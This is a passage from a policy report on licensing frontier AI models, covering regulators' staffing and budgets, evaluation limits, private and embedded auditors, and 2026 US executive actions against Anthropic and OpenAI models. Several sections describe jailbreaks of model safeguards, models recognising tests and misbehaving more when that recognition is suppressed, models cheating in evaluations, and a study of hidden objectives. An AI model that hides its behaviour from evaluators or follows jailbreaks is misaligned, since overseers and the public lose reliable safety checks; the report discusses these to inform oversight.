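An expiry date forces legislators to reconsider a law that may have outlived its purpose. It works badly if they are too busy or divided to renew a law that is still needed. In July 2023 the US programme for securing high-risk chemical plants expired after one senator blocked a quick renewal, and federal inspections stopped. The date also has to come soon enough to keep up with the technology. ARI's proposed nine-year term would span about 17 doublings even at METR's slowest rate. A two-year term would span about four, but Congress would have to return to the subject every two years.

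#### Standards and codes

Governments can also rely on soft law, meaning codes, guidelines and technical standards that they don't directly enforce. In *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, Marchant admits that soft law has faults and suggests it may be "the worst form of governance, except for all the others". Experts wrote the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models in less than a year, though they missed their deadline by more than two months. Companies can follow the code to show that they comply with the AI Act.

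Companies can refuse to sign a voluntary code, as Meta did with the EU's, and under a purely voluntary system the least careful developers would be the most likely to stay out. Industry experts also tend to dominate standards committees, because they have the knowledge and their employers pay for their time. Standards can also be slow, as the postponement of the EU's high-risk rules shows.

#### Temporary orders

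Several of the 2026 proposals in Congress would allow emergency orders, which let an official act before gathering the full evidence. US drug law has worked this way since the 1980s. Chemists can evade a ban on a named drug by slightly altering the molecule, so officials may temporarily ban a new substance that poses an imminent hazard. They must give 30 days' notice, which is about a third of the doubling time at METR's fastest rate. The ban lasts for up to two years, with a possible third, while they prepare a permanent one.

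But temporary powers can last a long time. In February 2018 the Drug Enforcement Administration used this power to ban a class of substances related to fentanyl. Congress repeatedly extended the ban and made it permanent in July 2025. The class-wide rule stopped chemists from evading the law by slightly changing a molecule, but it also made it harder to research substances that might have been harmless or medically useful. A similar order against every model derived from M1 would be hard to evade, but it could also stop work on harmless versions.

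#### AI in the regulator's office

Regulators could use AI to search for dangerous abilities in AI models, sort public comments and find rules that no longer make sense. This would help most with steps that involve a lot of routine work. METR estimates that the roughly 1,000 test runs in one of its evaluations should in theory take about a day. In practice they take at least one or two weeks, partly because equipment fails and several people have to review runs in which the model may have cheated. Better AI reviewers could shorten the process.

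But an AI reviewer might miss the tricks that the tested model uses, particularly if one company made both. Officials would still have to understand a decision well enough to defend it in court. Companies could also use AI to send the agency thousands of pages of comments and objections. AI would not have helped settle the dispute in Congress in September 2026.

### Who has to wait

Licensing also affects the pacing problem by shifting much of the burden of delay from the public to Marlpit, which can't sell M1 while officials work out how to test a new ability. If that takes six months, the longest time horizon doubles about twice in that period at METR's fastest rate.

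Marlpit would then have a strong reason to help the officials finish, for instance by giving them early access and paying for better tests, but an equally strong reason to press them to approve M1 before they understood it. A licensing rule also doesn't cover dangers that the law's definitions leave out. If Marlpit found a way to build an equally capable model below the threshold, it could release that model without approval, and lawmakers would have to start the slow process of changing the law again.

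## Whether regulators have the people, money and access to judge AI models

If Marlpit needed a licence for M1, how long it waited and how good the decision was would depend on the official's office. The American and British governments have offices that test frontier models, and the European Union has one that enforces its rules for such models. These offices are the closest thing to an AI licensing authority, though they were not designed to issue licences.

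### What the official would have to do

She would have to run evaluations of M1, judge Marlpit's safety case, inspect the security around the weights, follow research closely enough to know what to test for, and defend a refusal in court. The table gives a rough idea of what each task needs.

| Task | Staff | Computing power | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run evaluations | Engineers, and specialists in subjects such as biology and hacking | Perhaps a few hundred advanced chips | The model, including a version without safety filters |
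| Judge a safety case | People who have built or tested frontier models | Little, unless they repeat the developer's tests | Unredacted documents and the staff who wrote them |
| Inspect security | Security engineers | Little | Data centres, access logs and staff procedures |
| Follow research | Researchers who know the field | Enough for small experiments | Unpublished methods and plans for the next model |
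| Defend a refusal | Lawyers, and experts who can testify | None | Evidence that the office can show a judge |

Reviewers need more than the published document to assess a safety case properly. In 2026 METR, the non-profit that measures time horizons, reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating AI research. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report afterwards.

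Testing a model takes far less computing power than training one. A Federation of American Scientists memo, *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, cites an estimate that a government test centre would need 128 to 512 advanced chips. Meta used 16,000 to train one of its Llama models. Security is the harder problem, because some tests require the model's weights. The official would have to hold a copy of M1, and foreign spies could try to steal it from her instead of from Marlpit. The memo concludes that the government could not safely hold the weights without a very secure cluster.

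### CAISI's money

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Department of Commerce. Congress gave it $10 million in the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the previous two, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Other accounts put its 2026 funding at about $15 million. According to IFP, a Washington think tank, the additional $5 million or so comes from a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years.

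Comparisons with Britain also vary depending on which of the two figures they use. AISI has had a budget of £66 million a year, or roughly $88 million. That is nearly nine times CAISI's funding without the loan and almost six times its funding with it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives the lower ratio, and also reports that AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff. AISI has about 100 people, so CAISI probably has around 30. If those 30 did nothing but test 50 models a year, each model would get about 28 weeks of one person's time.

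Several proposals would give CAISI more.

| Proposal | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| House bill to write CAISI into law (H.R. 9363) | $20 million |
| IFP's "limited" CAISI | $26 million |
| The president's request for the 2027 fiscal year | $27 million |
| IFP's "equipped" CAISI | $84 million |
| Representative Jay Obernolte's estimate | Close to $100 million |
| The FAS memo | $67–155 million, plus $155–275 million to set up |

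IFP's limited version could run basic evaluations and set baseline standards. The equipped version could do all of CAISI's tasks under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, including frequent tests of foreign models and work with the intelligence agencies. IFP allows about $350,000 a year for each technical employee, including overheads, and sets computing at 8 per cent of staff and overhead costs. On that formula, most of the $84 million would go on people and about $5.7 million on computing. At $2 per chip-hour, that would run about 325 chips all year, which is within the FAS range.

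IFP also calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending on AISI as a share of the government's budget. This comparison is a weak argument for a larger CAISI, because testing M1 costs about as much in a large country as in a small one. The estimates based on staff and tasks are more useful. Obernolte proposed raising the House bill's figure to $100 million but withdrew the amendment. Transformer reported that House rules limited the committee to $20 million.

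### CAISI's troubled year

In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer reported that the administration's hostility to the company was part of the reason. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST also became CAISI's acting director.

In May the Commerce Department deleted from its website a description of CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let publication resume where possible, pointing out that CAISI's public reports had warned businesses about security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (Budd, 2026). Earlier that month, an executive order had assigned secret tests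 of models' cyber abilities to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

CAISI has good reason to keep some results secret, since a detailed account of how M1 breaks into hospital networks would help anyone who wanted to copy the attack. But if it publishes nothing, outside researchers can't check its test and hospitals can't act on the warning. CAISI could publish its conclusion and general method while withholding the details.

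In the autumn the administration renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, last updated on 30 September, lists six teams, none of them hiring. In October the White House planned to have three senior CAISI officials report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. By November CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

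Supporters of the move think it could bring CAISI more influence and money. CAISI had little of either before, and Transformer found that it played only a minor part in the government's decisions on Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Critics fear the White House will soften findings to suit the industry. A licensing authority would face stronger pressure than CAISI has faced. An official who can lose her job within days would find it hard to refuse a model the president wants released, or to approve one from a company he dislikes. Writing CAISI into law would make it harder to abolish but would not by itself protect its director.

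### AISI and the EU AI Office

AISI is part of the British government's science and technology department, DSIT, which planned to give it £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30 (DSIT, 2025). In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). If the Treasury spreads this evenly over the three financial years from 2027, AISI's yearly budget will rise to £100 million.

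The AI Security Institute (AISI) has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, and companies let it test leading models before release. It describes its access to their development methods as privileged. But its researchers are not told how companies train their top models, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article republished by The Star. Both accounts may be accurate if companies discuss their safeguards with AISI but not their training methods. AISI has no regulatory powers, so each company decides how much to show it.

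The EU AI Office has more power but has struggled to hire experts. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information from developers and access to their models, require them to reduce risks, and fine them up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. The office has more than 140 employees, of whom just over 40 work in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The others include lawyers, economists and people who promote the use of AI, which the European Commission's *European AI Office* lists among the office's tasks alongside enforcement.

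Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the EU AI Office still lacked a head of its safety unit and a lead scientific adviser when it had about 125 employees. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. That is about four times the size of the present safety unit, although staff in other units also work on these models.

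A good reputation among developers can help a government body get early access to a model, as happened with Anthropic's Mythos. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 but did not release it publicly. At first AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing, and it published its findings within six days. The EU's cybersecurity agency was offered access later. The AI Office could now demand access to a similar model if EU law covered it, but would still need people able to test it quickly.

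### How they compare with older regulators

The figures below for aviation, medicines and nuclear power are approximate and date from about 2024.

| Body | Staff | Annual budget |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | About 30 | $10 million, or $15 million with the loan |
| AISI | About 100 | £66 million (roughly $88 million) |
| EU AI Office | More than 140, with over 40 in AI safety | Part of the European Commission's budget |
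| FAA, aviation safety office | Over 7,000 | $1.7 billion |
| FDA | About 19,000 | About $7 billion |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | About 2,800 | Just under $1 billion |

The older agencies do much more than approve new products. The FAA's safety staff also oversee pilots and airlines, and the FDA is also responsible for food. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is the closest comparison because it oversees a small number of very expensive projects. It has about 30 employees for every operating power reactor, roughly as many as CAISI has for all frontier models. Some NRC employees work on hospital equipment and waste, but even without them the agency would have more staff per reactor than CAISI has per model.

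A large agency can still lack the right knowledge. The FAA had thousands of safety staff when it delegated most of the certification work on the 737 MAX to Boeing. Regulators of frontier AI mainly lack people who understand the newest models, and most of those people work for the companies that make them.

Governments can't match AI companies' pay. IFP based its estimate on a federal salary of $195,200, and AISI pays most staff no more than £145,000, almost the same amount. Some AISI employees turned down packages worth millions of dollars. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that CAISI should attract talented people for "tours of duty". This could work for a testing team, but a licensing authority would also need people who stay long enough to remember why they approved a model and to defend that decision in a lawsuit years later.

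Developers could pay for a larger CAISI through fees, as nuclear operators and drug companies do for their regulators. If five developers split the $84 million annual cost of an equipped CAISI equally, each would pay about $17 million, a small amount for a company that spends billions on computing.

### What AISI and CAISI have found

When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card that describes the model's abilities, risks and testing. Transformer reports that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable credit AISI with finding several vulnerabilities but do not credit CAISI with finding any.

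This suggests that AISI was more useful to the companies, but it doesn't fully measure either institute's work. Companies write the cards and choose what to include. CAISI may have passed on findings that the government wanted to keep secret, and it has spent time on Chinese models, whose developers don't acknowledge its work. Now that its public reports have stopped, outsiders have no good way to tell whether CAISI is finding little or just not disclosing what it finds.

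AISI has a strong published record for a body of its size, having found major gaps in the safeguards of every leading model it has tested. In spring 2026, its staff got past the safeguards on OpenAI's latest ChatGPT model in about six hours and obtained advice on hacking. They gave the results to OpenAI, which tried to fix the problem. If experts can break every model's safeguards, a licensing authority can't refuse all the models for that reason alone. It would have to judge how much skill and time an attacker would need.

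### What a test can and can't show

If M1 breaks into a copy of a hospital network during a test, the official knows it has the skill to do so, but she still has to find out whether the copy was as well defended as a real network. If M1 fails, she knows less, because it might succeed with better instructions, other software or more time.

The New York Times watched AISI's testers ask a chatbot how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused, but after the testers used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, it eventually gave a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. A tester who stopped at the refusal would have misjudged its safeguards. According to IFP, evaluators also have to experiment to find the software set-up that brings out a model's full abilities, then read hundreds of pages of its reasoning to find out why it succeeded or failed.

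Rare failures are difficult to find by any method. Suppose M1 completes 300 test tasks without once doing anything harmful. If its true failure rate were 1 per cent, the chance of such a clean result would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

so the official can be only about 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 per cent. If customers give M1 a million similar tasks a day, it could still fail up to 10,000 times a day. Real tasks may also differ from the test tasks in ways she hasn't thought of. Running more tests would reduce the statistical uncertainty but would not tell her whether she had chosen the right tasks.

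### Models that recognise a test

An evaluation is also less informative if the model behaves differently because it recognises the test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues showed models transcripts from both tests and real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a randomly chosen test transcript a higher probability than a randomly chosen real one about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. Much more capable models have been released since.

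A model could recognise a test and still behave as it otherwise would. In 2025 Anthropic tested whether this was true of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its researchers suppressed patterns inside the model that were associated with suspecting a test, and the model misbehaved moderately more in some cases. Ordinary tests had therefore made the model look a little better than it was.

AISI is studying the same problem. In November 2026, its directors warned the prime minister in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) that current safety techniques had "significant limitations". They saw "no reliable evidence" that the techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). They also said they were highly uncertain about how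 fast the danger was growing.

The official could make her tests more realistic by building them from records of real use, but she would need Marlpit's usage data. She could also look inside the model, as Anthropic did, but she would need M1's weights. A regulator that can only send questions to a finished model will therefore learn less from the answers as models get better at recognising tests.

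### How often a regulator would get it wrong

Suppose developers submit 50 models a year and two of them are dangerous. The official's test catches 80 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of safe ones. On average she will stop

2 × 0.8 = 1.6 dangerous models

and hold up

48 × 0.1 = 4.8 safe ones.

Only a quarter of the models she stops are dangerous, even though the test sounds fairly accurate, because safe models are so much more common. She also releases a dangerous model every two and a half years on average. The numbers are invented, but any test for a rare danger has this problem.

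She could use a second test. The table assumes that this test is as accurate as the first and that their errors are independent. The last row shows a single test that catches only 40 per cent of dangerous models, on the assumption that they often hide their abilities.

| Method | Dangerous models stopped | Dangerous models released | Safe models held up |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 1.6 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
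| Stop a model only if both tests flag it | 1.28 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Stop a model if either test flags it | 1.92 | 0.08 | 9.12 |
| One test, with models hiding abilities | 0.8 | 1.2 | 4.8 |

Whether a regulator should stop a model after one warning or wait for a second depends on how much harm would come from blocking a safe model and from allowing a dangerous one. Holding up nine safe models for a few months may be worth it to stop one that could kill thousands of people, but probably isn't if the likely harm is a series of minor frauds. The regulator could also treat the first warning as a reason to investigate further, which would avoid refusing many safe models but take more staff time.

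Nobody knows the real error rates for frontier models. If the official blocks M1, she will never find out whether it would have done harm. She could learn something by having developers secretly train models with a known dangerous ability and seeing whether her staff find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic similarly trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, and the team that could only use the model from outside did not. Four teams are too few to measure how much access helps, but the result supports giving a regulator access to more than a model's outputs.

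### Licensed private auditors

A government short of experts could rely on private ones. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describe one way to do this in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would choose the outcomes it wanted, such as a maximum acceptable risk of a serious cyberattack. Private regulators would compete to find ways to achieve them, and the government would license those whose methods worked. Each AI developer would have to hire a licensed regulator, which would set and enforce rules for the developer.

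Private firms could pay AI researchers much more than CAISI can, and could change their methods without waiting for a new federal rule. Competition would also push them to find cheaper tests. The draft Great American AI Act contained a weaker version of the idea. It would have required frontier companies to hire an auditor licensed by CAISI but let them ignore the auditor's recommendations.

The main danger is that developers would choose lenient auditors. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies gave top ratings to many risky securities, and the banks that issued them paid for the ratings. The pressure to be lenient could be worse in frontier AI because auditors would have so few customers. An auditor with five equally large clients would lose a fifth of its income if one left. The government could reduce this pressure by assigning auditors to developers and paying them from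 a common fund, but this would remove much of the competition that Hadfield and Clark want.

The government would still need staff who could judge whether an auditor was any good. Checking five auditors takes fewer people than testing 50 models, but those people need to be at least as skilled, because they have to notice what the auditors missed. CAISI would therefore need fewer staff with private auditing than without it, but probably still more than 30.

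### Evaluators inside the companies

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic began giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and can publish its conclusions without a company veto. Anthropic can still require narrow redactions. It argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, but that outsiders can read it and report their conclusions. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

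In November OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and can publish independently, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

Outsiders have already learned something through access that they would not have learned from public documents. In August, Anthropic announced that AI was making its research much faster, though not yet by a factor of two. METR read the private version of the same report, in which Anthropic was less sure. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and that the company thought a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. A legislator could easily have taken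 the public statement, though it was not false, to mean that the threshold was still some way off.

SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to restrain it, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those people. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR.

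The criticism is strongest on the evaluators' lack of authority. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors governments place in banks, but bank supervisors have a legal right to be there, and their agency can order the bank to change. If METR's team found that Anthropic was about to do something dangerous, it could object, publish a report and hope that others acted. Close ties to the company are harder to avoid, because the people able to judge frontier models have often worked or studied with the people who build them.

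A government could keep the benefits of this access and add some authority. It could give evaluators a legal right to stay, protect them from dismissal by the developer and require them to report serious dangers to CAISI. Government staff could also work beside the evaluators, learn the work and later carry out inspections themselves. CAISI would need enough people to read the reports and the legal power to respond.

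### Depending on the companies

A regulator that hires experts from AI companies may come to see the risks as the companies do. AISI's staff include people from OpenAI and Google, and Paul Christiano, the head of AI safety at CAISI, once led OpenAI's work on aligning its models. Such people know where to look for problems, but they may also have friends at the companies they test, hope to work there again, or share assumptions that nobody at the regulator thinks to question.

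Relying on a company for information can have a similar effect, even when no one is dishonest. If Marlpit tells the official which dangers to test for and lends her the tools, she may never test for one that Marlpit overlooked. Voluntary access makes this worse, because an institute that embarrasses a company may not get its next model early. The EU AI Office is less exposed to this pressure now that it can demand access, but AISI and CAISI still rely on companies' goodwill. In November, the British government set out its plans in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), asking companies to be transparent and offering them AISI's help with evaluation.

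Governments can become financially dependent on AI companies too. Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab, which is separate from AISI, will get £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in credits for using models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The credits may be an efficient way to do useful research, but if the government later restricted one of those models, it could disrupt its own laboratory.

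Rules on conflicts of interest can help, but they make recruitment harder. Ian Hogarth, who helped found AISI and now chairs it, sold his shares in Anthropic after joining. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 it was heading for a valuation of around $900 billion. A licensing authority would have good reason to require every examiner to sell such shares, but many of the people best qualified to examine M1 hold much of their wealth in them.

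## Official discretion and its legal limits in the United States in 2026

In 2026 American officials forced two frontier models offline, delayed a third and helped choose who could use them, although Congress had passed no law for licensing AI. These officials had wide discretion. In *Discretionary Justice* (1969), the legal scholar Kenneth Culp Davis held that an official has discretion when the effective limits on her power leave her free to choose what to do, or to do nothing. Because only effective limits count, a limit that nobody can enforce doesn't reduce her discretion.

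### Published rules and case-by-case decisions

Suppose a published rule requires the official to refuse M1 a licence if it breaks into more than five of 100 standard test networks, and to grant one otherwise. Marlpit can run the test before applying. If M1 breaks into three networks and she refuses anyway, a court can see that she broke the rule. If she approves a rival's model that broke into eight, Marlpit can point to the difference.

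If the official may refuse any release she thinks would endanger national security, Marlpit has to ask her what she wants and hope she doesn't change her mind. A judge would find it hard to say she was wrong, and outsiders could not easily tell whether she refused out of caution or because of a grudge.

But case-by-case decisions can address dangers that a fixed rule would miss. Marlpit could train M1 to fail the 100 published tests while leaving it able to break into other networks, and the rule would not cover a danger that researchers discovered last week. Because tests of AI go out of date quickly, any workable licensing law would leave officials some discretion. The law can still limit that discretion, for instance by listing the permitted grounds for refusal and setting a deadline.

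### Mythos and the June order

Anthropic, the developer of Mythos, imposed the first restrictions on the model. In April it judged Mythos too good at finding security flaws to release publicly, and shared it with a few dozen organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's managers decided which companies could use Mythos to repair their systems before criminals had anything similar.

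President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Under the text in the Federal Register, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber abilities. Marlpit could ask whether M1 qualified, but it had no right to see the standard. Developers in the voluntary scheme work with the government to choose their early customers, the "trusted partners".

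The order's disclaimer about licensing stops officials from treating the section it appears in as authority for a mandatory licence, but it doesn't forbid them to restrict models under other laws. Another section preserves departments' existing legal powers, and the order gives companies no rights that they can enforce in court. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of its existing powers.

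### The export controls of 12 June

In early June Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos-class model with safeguards against hacking. On the evening of 12 June it received a letter in which the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, forbade it to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence and threatened civil and criminal penalties. Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions, according to Bloomberg's account of the letter, carried by News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

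The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including some of Anthropic's staff. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, reports that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way round Fable's safeguards, and used it to find software flaws and write code that exploited them. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had described the problem only verbally. It called the jailbreak narrow and said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without one. It repeated its view that government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that was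 "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Lutnick restored access in two steps. On 26 June he allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, citing progress in talks, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models after Anthropic promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases and report malicious activity. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked the jailbreak in over 99 per cent of cases. CAISI tested the safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

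The shutdown had lasted 18 days. Lutnick reserved the right to demand a licence again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Lawyers at Spencer Fane point out that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at first. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

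OpenAI complied the next day. It described its early customers as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", but Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the participation of around 20 companies. Officials shared in the decision about who got early access only if they could remove names from OpenAI's list. OpenAI released the model broadly on 9 July, a day after Axios reported that the administration had approved the release.

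By mid-July, government approval had apparently become a regular requirement. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a CNBC report that officials were dictating which organisations could join the early-access programmes at both Anthropic and OpenAI. The White House maintained that participation was voluntary, but CNBC's sources disputed this.

### The August framework, the accord and the task force

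In early August, the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework required by the June order, but it did not publish it. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked for its release so that members of Congress could use it when writing their own rules. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) asked which models it covered, who had access to it and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

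President Trump published the accord that he and six companies signed on 29 September. The companies agreed to hire independent auditors to check whether their AI systems worked as intended, and to try to stop those systems from hacking others. Trump called the accord "almost like a constitution", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). But the terms are voluntary, so a company can stop complying with them.

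On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal work on AI. Its other members are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). They report to Trump and his chief of staff. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted that Trump had not specified the group's powers. By early December the group had nonetheless set frontier developers a 31 December deadline for hiring external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

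The table separates what the government ordered from what it requested or agreed.

| Measure | Legal form | Could a company lawfully refuse? | Did the government publish the text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Instructions to federal agencies | Yes | Yes |
| Letter of 12 June to Anthropic | Licence requirement with penalties | No | No, but reporters saw it |
| Limits on GPT-5.6 | Request | Yes | No, but OpenAI disclosed the request |
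| August framework | Voluntary scheme | Yes, by the administration's account | No |
| September accord | Voluntary agreement | Yes | Yes |

Only the letter to Anthropic legally compelled a company to act, but it changed what the other measures meant. When White House officials made their request to OpenAI, Anthropic's two best models had been offline for 13 days, and OpenAI's managers had good reason to think the Commerce Department could send them a similar letter.

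### Whether the officials were right to act quickly

The strongest defence of the June order is that officials can reverse a mistaken shutdown within days, but not a successful attack. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that Amazon and other companies had warned officials that the models were open to malicious use. Officials had to decide before anyone had fully checked those warnings. Without a law written for AI, an export-control letter was one of the few fast tools they had. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* observes that Commerce may have no alternative to such private directives unless the government adopts broader safety rules.

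Suppose the jailbreak created a one-in-1,000 chance each day of an attack that would do $50 billion in damage. The expected loss would be $50 million a day, and officials would be right to order a shutdown that cost users $20 million a day. But if attackers could get the same help from other models, the shutdown might remove only a tenth of the risk. It would then prevent $5 million in expected losses a day while still costing users $20 million. These figures are invented, but they show why Anthropic's argument that rival models offered the same help mattered. Spencer Fane reports that Anthropic's tests confirmed that GPT-5.5 and one of Anthropic's own older models could provide this help, and that more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated.

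The order was also poorly matched to the danger. An American criminal could use a jailbreak as easily as a foreigner could. Lutnick relied on an export law, so he had to base the ban on nationality. It led to a complete shutdown only because Anthropic could not tell its customers apart by nationality.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). The need to act quickly can excuse the lack of review on the first evening, but it is a weaker excuse for giving Anthropic no written reasons in the following days, when officials were talking to the company every day.

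### Licensing without standards or appeal

Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues in the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amount to licensing. He writes that the president now decides what standards frontier models must meet, who gets them early and when the public may have them. He accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but he objects to a president exercising this power in secret, without authority from Congress.

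Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in Trump's White House in 2025 and co-wrote the proposal to regulate large developers, has criticised the system from the right on similar grounds. People who distrust licensing have particular reason to dislike this version. A company facing a licensing statute can at least read it, estimate how long approval will take and tell investors how likely it is, none of which Anthropic could do on 12 June.

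In July, a defender of the administration could fairly argue that 18 days of controls on one company and two weeks of limited access at another hardly made a licensing system. That argument became less convincing as the government took a role in choosing early users. In December, Hashim and colleagues wrote that the MONITOR Act, a new Senate bill that would require approval before release, would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

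### The dispute over defence contracts

Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the government when Lutnick's letter arrived. It had refused to let the Defense Department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human control, while the department insisted on using them for all lawful purposes. After talks broke down, the department declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" (Fortune, 2026), a label that can shut a company out of defence work. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding them probably unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation under another law.

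Given this history, it is reasonable to ask whether officials also chose Anthropic's models for export controls because they disliked the company. Commerce did not restrict other models that could reportedly do the same things. The White House had removed CAISI's new director in April, partly because he had worked at Anthropic.

There is also evidence on the other side. The warning came from Amazon, which had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and had little to gain from hurting it. Commerce lifted the controls fairly quickly, after a government laboratory praised the new safeguards. OpenAI also had to delay a release, though it had signed its own contract with the Defense Department. None of this settles Lutnick's motive. If he had been required to explain in writing why he restricted only these two models, outsiders could have checked his explanation.

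### What the statutes allow

An executive order binds federal agencies, but the president can't use one to make companies get a licence unless Congress or the Constitution has given him that power. The Supreme Court applied this principle in 1952, when it ruled that President Truman couldn't seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War. Officials who want to hold back M1 therefore need a statute.

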